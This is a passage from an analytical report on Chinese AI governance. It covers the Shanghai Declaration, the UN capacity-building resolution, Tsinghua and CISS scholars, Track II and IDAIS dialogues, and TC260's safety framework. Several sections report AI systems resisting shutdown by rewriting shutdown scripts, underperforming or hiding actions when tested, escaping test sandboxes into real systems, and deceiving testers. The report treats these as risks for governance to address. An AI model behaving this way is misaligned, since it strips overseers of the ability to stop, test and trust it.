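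The Declaration repeats much of the Initiative, down to the list of terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals, so it seems less likely that the drafters left out a principle just because Xi had already announced it. That explanation is still possible, since Cai describes the Declaration as a way to extend and implement the Initiative, which would not require restating everything in it.

The occasion is a more plausible explanation. WAIC is a place to do business, and China Daily put the agreements reached there in 2024 at more than 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion). Officials who wanted to attract investors and win over foreign guests had little reason to bring up the risk of losing control of AI. The declaration was also written as an international "we", so it had to avoid anything a guest might dispute, which would also explain the softer language on sanctions and sovereignty. Without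 the drafts this is a guess, but it fits the other changes better than a loss of interest in control does.

### What developing countries lack

The Declaration welcomes both North-South cooperation, between rich and poor countries, and South-South cooperation, among developing countries. China calls itself a developing country, so it usually presents its aid as South-South. That label is becoming awkward, because China's AI industry has much more in common with America's than with Zambia's. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls China an important member of the Global South (the diplomatic name for developing countries), but does so in a chapter on China's part in North-South cooperation.

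According to the same report, about 2.2 billion people have no internet access, many countries lack the reliable electricity that data centres need, and about a third of each year's computer science graduates from African universities eventually leave for richer countries.

Language adds a less obvious cost. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and their software splits text into tokens in a way that suits English. An English word typically takes one token, while its equivalent in Swahili, Thai or Amharic may take several and sometimes more than a dozen. A business in East Africa can therefore pay several times as much as an American one to ask the same model the same question.

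### The UN resolution and China's plan

China took these problems to the UN in a resolution on capacity building, adopted on 1 July 2024. Capacity building covers the training, infrastructure, data and technology that help poorer countries develop, use and govern AI. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists 28 initial co-sponsors, including Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Zambia, but no Western government. By the time the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, it had 143 co-sponsors, including the United States.

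The resolution encourages governments to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so any transfer is voluntary. It excludes military AI. It asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face, but "within existing resources", meaning without new funding.

The resolution refers repeatedly to human rights and to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the title of an American-led resolution that the Assembly adopted in March with China's support. The Declaration, published three days later, does not mention human rights. Evidently China accepts such language only when it needs other governments' support. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, which also reproduces the plan that followed.

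Wang Yi announced that plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, at the UN in late September. Its five goals are infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data, and safe and controllable AI. It also lists ten actions, nine of which begin with a statement that China or its government "is ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories or develop data in more languages. The plan's only numerical commitment is to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. On safety, China backs common methods of risk assessment under the UN, proposes joint assessments of AI research and applications, and offers to share its practices in testing and certification.

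### What China has delivered

China and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai within two months of the resolution, and nearly 40 countries took part, according to Wang Yi. In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends at the UN to continue work on the subject, and representatives of more than 80 countries came to its first meeting.

A second workshop, held in Beijing in May 2025, brought together 37 representatives from 35 developing countries (Zhao, 2025, *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*). A third followed in Shanghai that October, with 38 participants from 21 countries, according to the Fudan report. Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian diplomat who attended, called the pace "remarkably fast" (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025, *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai*).

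Progress was slow compared with the plan's promise of ten events after the first workshop. Only two workshops in the series, both held in 2025, count toward the ten. The number of workshops had not risen by May 2026, when China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) credited the Group of Friends with four open meetings and three workshops in China, for nearly 200 representatives in all.

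China may have met the target through courses run by other ministries, since the plan's phrase "workshops and seminars" could include them. In a call for proposals, *2025年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南*, China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered to fund 21 AI courses for developing countries in 2025, each lasting at least 15 days with at least 20 people. If all of them ran, they would have reached at least 420 people, several times as many as the diplomats' workshops. The budget was 4.2 million yuan (roughly $580,000), or about $28,000 a course. In July 2026 Xi promised a larger effort, with 5,000 training places over five years.

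All these figures measure attendance, and they do not show whether participants later trained a model, drafted a law or tested a system. The Fudan report warns that cooperation limited to equipment purchases, platform access or short-term training may not transfer real ability, and a six-day workshop with company visits is short-term training. The report's more substantial examples come from companies and open models. Ugandan developers, for instance, used Alibaba's Qwen 3 to build a model that covers 31 local languages.

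### What China gains

The first aim in the science ministry's call for proposals is to serve China's overall diplomacy, especially by keeping promises that the country's leaders have made abroad. A later aim is to publicise China's technological achievements, which the workshops seem to do well. After visiting companies and universities, a Belarusian professor at the October 2025 workshop said that every big Chinese company could build a large language model from scratch.

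China also benefits commercially. Chinese cloud providers are building data centres in the Gulf and supplying government departments in Southeast Asia, and the Fudan report acknowledges that customers who commit early to one supplier's technology often find it expensive to leave. The report makes this point about Western companies, but leaving Huawei would cost about as much.

The political return is clearest in how Chinese media used the UN vote. People's Daily (2024), the Party's newspaper, wrote that the resolution proved "small yard, high fence" policies were against the trend of the times. US officials use that phrase to describe their own chip controls, and the United States had co-sponsored the resolution. Lingua Sinica's *AI Global Forum* adds that Fu presented Xi's 2023 Initiative as the foundation of the Group of Friends' work, and that "friendship" in Chinese diplomacy usually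 carries an expectation that partners will accommodate Beijing's core interests. It cites no case in which China made training conditional on political support. Zambia, the group's co-chair, has its own priorities. Its ambassador, Chola Milambo, said in May 2026 that capacity building was a partnership, not a transfer, and that gaps in computing power, data and financing could leave poor countries further behind.

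### Development as a condition of safety

Chinese officials and scholars argue that all this does not come at the expense of safety, because a country cannot govern a technology it does not understand. The Fudan report argues that governments without technical staff are bad at spotting and stopping deepfakes, data theft and AI-enabled cyberattacks, and so suffer most from them. It also argues that rules written by a small group of rich countries will not contain these risks, because the risks cross borders, and that such rules fit poorer countries badly.

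This argument is sound for misuse. A criminal group can attack from wherever the police are weakest, and an agreement to share warnings is of little use to a government with nobody qualified to read them.

It is much weaker for loss of control. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the models that might cause it, and training officials in Lusaka or Cairo will not change how those companies test them. Governments can report progress on connectivity and skills without addressing that problem. The Fudan report gives some grounds for this worry. It recommends that China take an active part in safety cooperation, but also that it place development "at the center of AI governance" and keep security concerns from dominating. The report correctly notes that the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 also moved away from safety toward innovation and investment.

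If development is meant to make governance safer, as China argues, some of the training courses should teach officials how to assess a model or respond to an incident. In describing its AI courses, the science ministry mentions energy, manufacturing, medicine and agriculture. The third workshop covered inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial applications and education. Neither list includes safety testing, and the figures Chinese officials have given for the plan's results do not include any joint risk assessments.

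## Tsinghua University's institutes and reports

Chinese academics write about losing control of AI far more openly than the ministries do, and several of the best-known academics work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua is a leading state university with many ties to government, so foreigners often treat its scholars' views as a preview of official policy. That is sometimes reasonable, but the scholars disagree with one another, and the evidence that officials listen to them is much stronger than the evidence that officials follow their suggestions.

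### The people

Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, heads I-AIIG, the university's institute for AI governance. Xue also chairs the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) from Pekingnology, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy writing. The committee wrote the science ministry's AI principles of 2019 and ethical norms of 2021.

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a foreign policy think tank founded in November 2018. One of its two stated objectives is to offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led it in its early years and still takes part in meetings with foreign scientists. CISS approaches AI through questions of war, diplomacy and relations with the United States, whereas I-AIIG deals more with regulation and development.

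Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who runs Tsinghua's College of AI, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In an interview with Jin (2025), *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao pointed out that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove that a large language model will never deceive its user. Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist and former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, records Zhang's calls for research to define red lines and for "safety by design", which means building in safeguards from the start.

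Xue gave the plainest warning to a Chinese audience in a People's Daily interview in July 2026, translated by Pekingnology (2026). He divided AI risk into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. He also said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems, and that a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers "must be avoided". When asked whether a pause in development could work, he did not answer directly. The rest of the interview is complimentary about Xi's foresight and China's sense of responsibility. The interview's publication in the Party's main newspaper shows that a senior adviser may discuss runaway self-improvement in public, but it does not commit any ministry to preventing it.

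### Routes into government

Formal advice is the best-documented route. Xue's committee produced non-binding texts that the science ministry issued. CISS says it does research projects for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. It says this work contributes to policymaking but does not name any policy that resulted.

The scholars also meet officials in person. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), Xue spoke on AI governance in March 2026 at a forum hosted by the State Council's research centre, on a panel with a former vice minister of science. In July 2025 Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Concordia AI reported that AI safety was on the agenda, but that the official summary did not specify which risks they discussed.

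Beyond this, influence is mostly presumed, usually from similar wording, which is weak evidence. In September 2024 Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement calling AI safety a "global public good", and a year later a CISS fellow described this as China's own position. Officials may have taken the phrase from the scientists. But Chinese diplomats often talk about public goods anyway, and when Premier Li Qiang used a similar phrase in July 2025, he applied it to AI, not to AI safety.

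China's leadership also hears from AI experts outside Tsinghua. Gao Wen led an earlier Politburo study session on AI, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Three months later, Zheng warned publicly that AI could exceed human control if it directed its own training.

Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that companies, universities and specialist researchers in both countries hold much of the advanced knowledge about frontier AI risk, while governments have the power to act on it. Xiao wants more systematic channels between these experts and governments, which suggests that the existing ones are patchy.

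Officials may also value these scholars for representing China well abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backs CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly to take part in global discussions. The same motive could explain much of the official support for Tsinghua's meetings with foreigners, but it would not make the scholars' own concern less sincere.

### The report on "measurable" governance

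*Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), by the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), is a ten-page review of the year, published for a meeting in Melbourne that November. Its main conclusion is that growing activity has not made AI governance effective. Governments hold summits, pass laws and issue initiatives, but most international efforts end in statements of principle. I-AIIG says these statements create "an illusion of action" while the gap between the technology and its regulation grows.

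I-AIIG blames four "structural contradictions", a term with a long history in Chinese Marxism. First, AI changes quickly, while regulators need stable facts to write rules, so the rules always come late. Second, many policymakers treat development and governance as opposites and conclude that governance can wait. Third, states that see AI as a strategic asset loosen their rules at home and build alliances abroad instead of accepting rules that bind everyone. Fourth, regulators lack the necessary tools, above all a common "yardstick" for turning broad agreement into standards.

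The last of these is more a shortage than a contradiction. The second is close to the Party's formula of development and security, although I-AIIG presents it as a finding about the world in general. The third explains the most because it also accounts for the other failures. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to postpone regulation even if it has good tools and understands the danger.

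I-AIIG writes that highly autonomous AI has "demonstrated tendencies toward deception and self-replication", and that keeping such systems under human control without losing their capabilities is a key challenge. Before anyone deploys these systems, it wants there to be ways to explain them, supervise them and align their aims with those of the people responsible for them. Later it warns of "technological runaway" in a powerful system without effective brakes. This is stronger language than anything in the 2023 Initiative or the Shanghai Declaration. However, I-AIIG cites no experiment for the claim about deception and self-replication, does not say which models showed these tendencies or under what conditions, and does not mention biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

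The four recommendations are mostly familiar:

- Regulators should use sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, and should write safety and ethics into technical standards before products reach the market.
- Rival states should pick out areas where they still share an interest, such as safety, alignment and basic science, and hold regular talks on them.
- Scientists and industry bodies should have a larger part in setting standards and red lines, and companies should turn their voluntary safety frameworks into something that others can audit.
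- Governance itself should become measurable, through a "systematic, quantifiable framework" for evaluating it.

The last proposal, which gives the report its title, is mainly about measuring countries rather than AI models. I-AIIG's framework would show whether a country combines strong technology with weak regulation, or advanced governance with too little innovation. The institute expects this to reduce misjudgment between governments, show each of them where it is weak, steer money toward neglected work such as safety research, and make different countries' rules more compatible.

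I-AIIG refers to "the Index" as if it already existed, but gives no indicators, weights, data or scores, and does not say who would do the scoring. The choice of indicators matters because an index that counted laws, summits and ethics committees would reward the activity that I-AIIG calls superficial. An index of results could measure what share of a country's frontier models outsiders had tested before release, or how quickly companies report serious incidents. Governments would find those figures harder to produce and more embarrassing to publish.

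#### Criticism of the West and silence on China

I-AIIG describes American policy as serving great power rivalry through deregulation, new computing infrastructure and the export of American technology as a package. It presents the European Union as trying to catch up and regulate at once, and notes that the EU has begun to trim its AI Act to reduce the burden on companies. I-AIIG says the AI summits have produced little more than voluntary commitments. It is especially critical of the Paris summit of February 2025, which it says weakened the safety agenda of the earlier meetings at Bletchley and Seoul and let major powers display their differences. Although China favours the UN, I-AIIG expects the new UN scientific panel and global dialogue to have limited influence because they are advisory and have no means of enforcement.

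These criticisms are fair, but I-AIIG directs none of them at China. It credits Beijing with "integrating development with governance" without offering evidence that the integration works. It complains that voluntary initiatives fail to create enforceable limits, yet it welcomes Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments as a step from principles to "practical implementation". A Chinese university institute has obvious reasons to be tactful about its own government, and the general criticism of "development first, governance later" may be meant partly for readers in China, but a neutral index would still have to give China a score.

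#### Before and after

The 2025 report marks a change in the interests of the Institute for AI International Governance, from what AI could do for a government in an emergency to whether governments could keep up with AI. The institute's *Research Reports*, a list of earlier publications, includes several summaries of its annual forum and an April 2021 report on the use of AI against Covid-19 in China.

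The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does not seem to have built the index yet. As of October 2026, its home page featured the 2025 report but no index and no 2026 overview. The institute spent part of the year on UN diplomacy, including an event on scientific cooperation at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July.

Xue returned to measurement that summer in the speech translated as *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. He said institutions should turn fairness, transparency and explainability into "measurable and enforceable technical requirements", and listed audits, certification and liability rules as ways to do it. He compared AI to the car, which changed society only after governments and companies had added roads, driving licences, traffic lights and insurance. The comparison works well for hospitals or self-driving lorries, where societies can learn from accidents,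 but badly for loss of control, where even one accident might be disastrous. Xue seems aware of this, since he said in the People's Daily interview that past experience would not be enough for the new problems and preparation had to come first.

### Is the definition of AI risk a contest for power?

Two months before I-AIIG called for a common yardstick, Dong (2025), a colleague at CISS, argued in the China Daily essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries could not agree on one. Dong observes that scientists from many countries repeatedly warn of the same dangers at conferences, but their governments then go back to competing. Dong asks why, if the threat is to everyone's survival, it does not unite them.

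Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. A nuclear blast and climate change can be measured, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines, so each party prefers a definition that suits it. Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthiness, where they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise choose safety tests that favor their own methods.

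Dong concludes from this that the normal order has been reversed, with people constructing a story about risk before they work out the technical threats. Dong considers a single global framework "neither achievable nor necessary" and argues that countries should run different systems side by side and learn from the results. Dong adds that calling risk constructed does not mean denying reality, and that technical research and emergency plans remain essential.

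Dong is right about some questions. No experiment can determine whether a society should worry more about lost jobs or about a small chance of catastrophe, and any legal definition of "unacceptable risk" will help some companies and hurt others. Dong also applies the argument to China, which is unusual in an essay for a state newspaper.

But a speaker's motive affects only how much weight a listener should give the speaker's word, not whether a factual claim is true. Whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus doesn't depend on who profits from saying so. Suppose a company would issue a warning with 90 percent probability if a danger were real, and with 80 percent probability if it were not, because warnings attract attention. A listener who first thought the danger 10 percent likely should raise that estimate to about 11 percent on hearing the warning. If the company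 would have issued the warning with only 10 percent probability if there were no danger, the listener should raise the estimate to 50 percent. A self-interested warning is therefore weak evidence for the danger, not evidence against it.

The remedy is to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker, such as experiments that rivals can repeat. A warning also counts for more when people with conflicting interests agree on it. Chinese scientists have little to gain from the idea that American companies are indispensable, yet Yao, Zhang and Xue have signed statements about loss of control alongside American and European colleagues.

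Dong's opening puzzle also has a simpler solution. Two governments can both believe in a danger and still race if each fears that stopping alone would hand the technology to the other. I-AIIG makes much the same point in its third contradiction. The American government also did not fit Dong's description by September 2025, because the Trump administration had turned its attention from risk to winning the AI race.

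Whoever chose the indicators for I-AIIG's index would be defining good governance for everyone else, and Dong's reasoning in the essay suggests that every government would lobby for indicators on which it scored well.

### The dialogue with Brookings

CISS has been trying to agree on definitions with Americans through an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. It has held 14 rounds since October 2019 with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. These are known as Track II talks, in which former officials and experts take part but do not speak for their governments. The two teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

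The two sides' early work produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Dong, who took part, told China Daily that they partly wanted to understand why each side defined a term differently, which helped them see where their ideas of risk diverged.

Recent rounds have moved closer to frontier AI risk. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked on sorting AI risks into tiers and used specific scenarios to discuss how to manage them (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In Munich in February 2026, participants discussed the meaning of "loss of control", misuse by non-state groups, nuclear and biological security, and ways of aligning AI to prevent loss of control (CISS, 2026). Clarifying "loss of control" is useful because it could mean anything from a drone that ignores an order to a system that nobody can shut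 down. CISS did not publish an agreed definition with its account of the meeting.

CISS's writing for this audience differs in tone from Dong's essay. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, treat several dangers as facts shared by both countries. Xiao worries most about cyberattacks, biological misuse, and one government mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Xiao therefore proposes better communication about major incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, adds loss of control, models that nobody can interpret, and terrorists' use of AI. Sun would like the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

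The Americans make modest claims for the dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part, says it rests on mutual interest rather than trust. He values it because participants can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". Participants also have time for long discussions and studies that serving officials cannot fit in. Ryan Hass of Brookings describes progress as uneven, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and occasional sudden advances.

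Deniability also makes Track II's influence hard to trace, because a government that adopts an idea from it need not admit doing so. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, a subject close to the dialogue's work. Sun discusses that agreement at length but does not credit the dialogue. CISS has since held four similar rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

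### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together more scientists than diplomats, and their statements are much blunter. Yao and Zhang founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first meeting was held in England soon after Xi announced his Initiative. Four more followed, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

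#### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting produced a list of red lines, meaning capabilities, behaviours or outcomes that must never occur. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five and makes clear that the list is not complete.

| Red line | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI that can copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help | How much human help is enough |
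| Power seeking | An AI that acts to increase its power and influence unduly | What counts as "unduly" |
| Weapons | An AI that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | An AI that can carry out attacks by itself and cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
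| Deception | An AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

The deception line protects the other four. A test for dangerous capabilities is worthless if the model can hide them from the tester.

To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would bear the burden of showing that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

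Xue, Fu, Yao and Zhang all signed, as did the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, signed five months after China issued the 2023 Initiative. The audit proposal is hard to reconcile with China's official position. In the Initiative, China insisted on sovereignty and respect for differences between national policies, and an outside body that could shut a country out of world markets would override both.

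After drafting the statement, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' description of a private meeting. It shows that the proposal reached officials, but polite interest does not commit them to acting on it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, called for agreements on emergency preparedness, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and research into how to independently check the safety claims of other countries and companies.

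#### Shanghai, July 2025

At the fourth meeting, the signatories stated that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies of deception. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises three demands. Governments should require developers to test advanced models thoroughly, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should find ways to make systems safe by design instead of adding safeguards later.

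Several of the earlier Beijing red lines concern what an AI is able to do, while the Shanghai statement, which was about models that deceive their testers, refers to actions an AI must never take. As models grow more capable, limits on behaviour are easier to maintain than limits on capability, because a developer can train a model not to use a dangerous skill it has. They also require more trust, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

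The signatories are some of the best evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Besides Xue, Fu, Yao and Zhang, they include Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank and model tester. State-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted the meeting. So the people who would write a Chinese test for deception had helped agree on why one was needed, although they did not sign on behalf of the ministry.

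#### London, April 2026

The fifth statement is mainly about misuse. Its signatories, again including Yao and Zhang, predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the text in English and Chinese. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This looks like a translation error, and neither version includes a calculation for its figures.

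In London, the scientists came closer than I-AIIG to proposing a measurable rule. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities, without setting any themselves. A model above the threshold would have to be tested, and its release would possibly be delayed. They wanted a legal agreement to establish this, not voluntary promises alone, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

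They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall them after release. For these models they also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, while admitting that this would only slow its spread. Both measures would strongly affect Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which release their best models openly.

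## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Tsinghua's scientists can call for tests and red lines, but TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the national standards. Every September since 2024, it has also published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the most detailed technical account of AI risk from any Chinese state body. The latest version, released on 14 September 2026, describes AI models that disable their own shutdown scripts and hide their abilities from testers. The framework is guidance and does not legally bind companies.

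### Who writes it and who reads it

CAC, the internet and AI regulator, guides the drafting. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in CAC's data and technical support centre, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, and other research institutes and companies, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The acknowledgements in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so some companies that later standards will cover helped describe the risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as a way for CAC to keep its influence over AI policy, where the industry ministry and the economic planner also have claims.

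Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts the interview in English, and 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) has a fuller Chinese transcript, in which the word for "benchmark" is 标尺, a measuring rule. Companies therefore have a reason to follow the framework before any official makes it compulsory, and Wen also said that customers will trust them more if they do.

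TC260 publishes the framework in both Chinese and English, and the translation fills more than half of version 3.0's roughly 130 pages. Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 was meant as diplomacy and concluded that its main audience was domestic, because the first version had already led to Chinese standards and TC260 had launched the second at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy texts, likewise classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event as version 2.0. Concordia AI titled its brief on the new text "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump", but the framework comes out every September, so its release date is weak evidence of diplomatic timing.

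### Classify, counter, govern

All three versions have the same "core logic" (核心逻辑). TC260 first classifies the risks, then proposes technical countermeasures, and then adds governance measures for officials, companies and industry bodies. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the countermeasures have the same three headings as the risks, so readers can look up a risk and find its countermeasures. The governance chapter covers policy design, officials' expertise, regulatory sandboxes, safety management and international consensus. A final chapter gives separate advice to model developers, application builders, operators and users.

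The warning in version 2.0 about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction shows how the steps connect. TC260 was concerned about AI systems that retrieve documents while composing an answer. As one technical countermeasure, it proposed keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. As a governance measure, it called for a national system for assessing AI safety. Filtering the training data addresses only part of the risk, because a model that searches the internet can still find the excluded material. The developer would also have to control what the model retrieves.

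Version 3.0 sorts risks into three classes according to where they come from.

| Class | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the software around them | Invented answers; poisoned training data; a model that deceives its testers |
| Application (应用) | People misusing AI, or AI going wrong in use | An attacker who hijacks an agent's login; a surgical robot that injures a patient; automated cyberattacks |
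| Derivative (衍生) | Wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Damage to social structures; AI that slips out of human control |

The official English contents page translates 衍生 as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and as "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. Geopolitechs gives everyday examples of this class of risk, including lost jobs, data centres' electricity use, and students who lose creativity by relying on AI.

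TC260 divides loss of control among three classes of risk. It lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, deceiving testers and refusing users' instructions as inherent risks, and an agent launching an attack on its own initiative as an application risk. This makes sense as engineering, since each behaviour needs a different fix, but no single chapter covers what a developer should do about loss of control as a whole.

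In the supply chain section of the inherent class, TC260 accuses "individual countries" (个别国家) of using technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. The complaint comes from the 2023 Initiative, and the framework puts it in the same class as technical risks such as invented answers and biased algorithms. The word anquan covers both kinds of problem, but an American chip embargo has little in common with a model that makes things up, and no standard for Chinese developers can remedy the embargo.

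### From a remote possibility to reported incidents

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project. TC260 was much more specific than Xi had been. It could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The tentative wording was appropriate in 2024, when the systems it described did not yet exist.

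Version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, made the scenario more detailed. AI would make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gather resources, replicate and seek power. TC260 also added a fifth governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控, which Reuters translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The verb 失控 means to lose control, and Chinese speakers also use it of cars and tempers. An expert commentary on CAC's website partly clarified the meaning, explaining that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important changes because it brought existential risk into policy.

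Most of the other additions concerned nearer-term problems. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life. In version 1.0, TC260 had referred only vaguely to "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", but in version 2.0 it stated that AI reduces the value of labour and the demand for traditional workers. It also discussed open-weight models, for the first time in an authoritative Chinese text, warning that flaws could spread from a base model to everything developers build on it and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models".

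#### Agents and cyberattacks in version 3.0

Version 3.0 is mainly about AI that takes actions. Wen says that in late 2025 large models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks as agents. TC260 now gives separate sections to agents and to embodied AI, meaning systems that control robots, vehicles and other machines. It worries that software mistakes now have physical consequences.

The biggest change from the earlier versions is in a boxed passage on "unintended autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为), which reports three kinds of incident. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to finish their task. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that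 such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and casts doubt on the validity of safety tests.

TC260 attributes these incidents to "relevant industry reports" without naming the models or companies, so they are hard to check. But they resemble cases described elsewhere. Reuters reports an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, and says that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a British government test sandbox in August. TC260's point depends little on which country the models came from. It had gone from declining to rule out a future danger in 2024 to describing reported incidents two years later.

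The section on cyberattacks begins with two fairly familiar risks. People with little skill can now order an attack in ordinary language, and defences that look for known patterns cannot keep up with attacks that change their methods. The third, less familiar risk is that an agent with a legitimate task may "spontaneously generate" (自发生成) an intention to attack and carry the attack out without any person wanting it. In a severe case, TC260 expects large-scale incidents without warning. The day before the release, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, raised a more conventional fear, writing that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

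#### Recursive self-improvement

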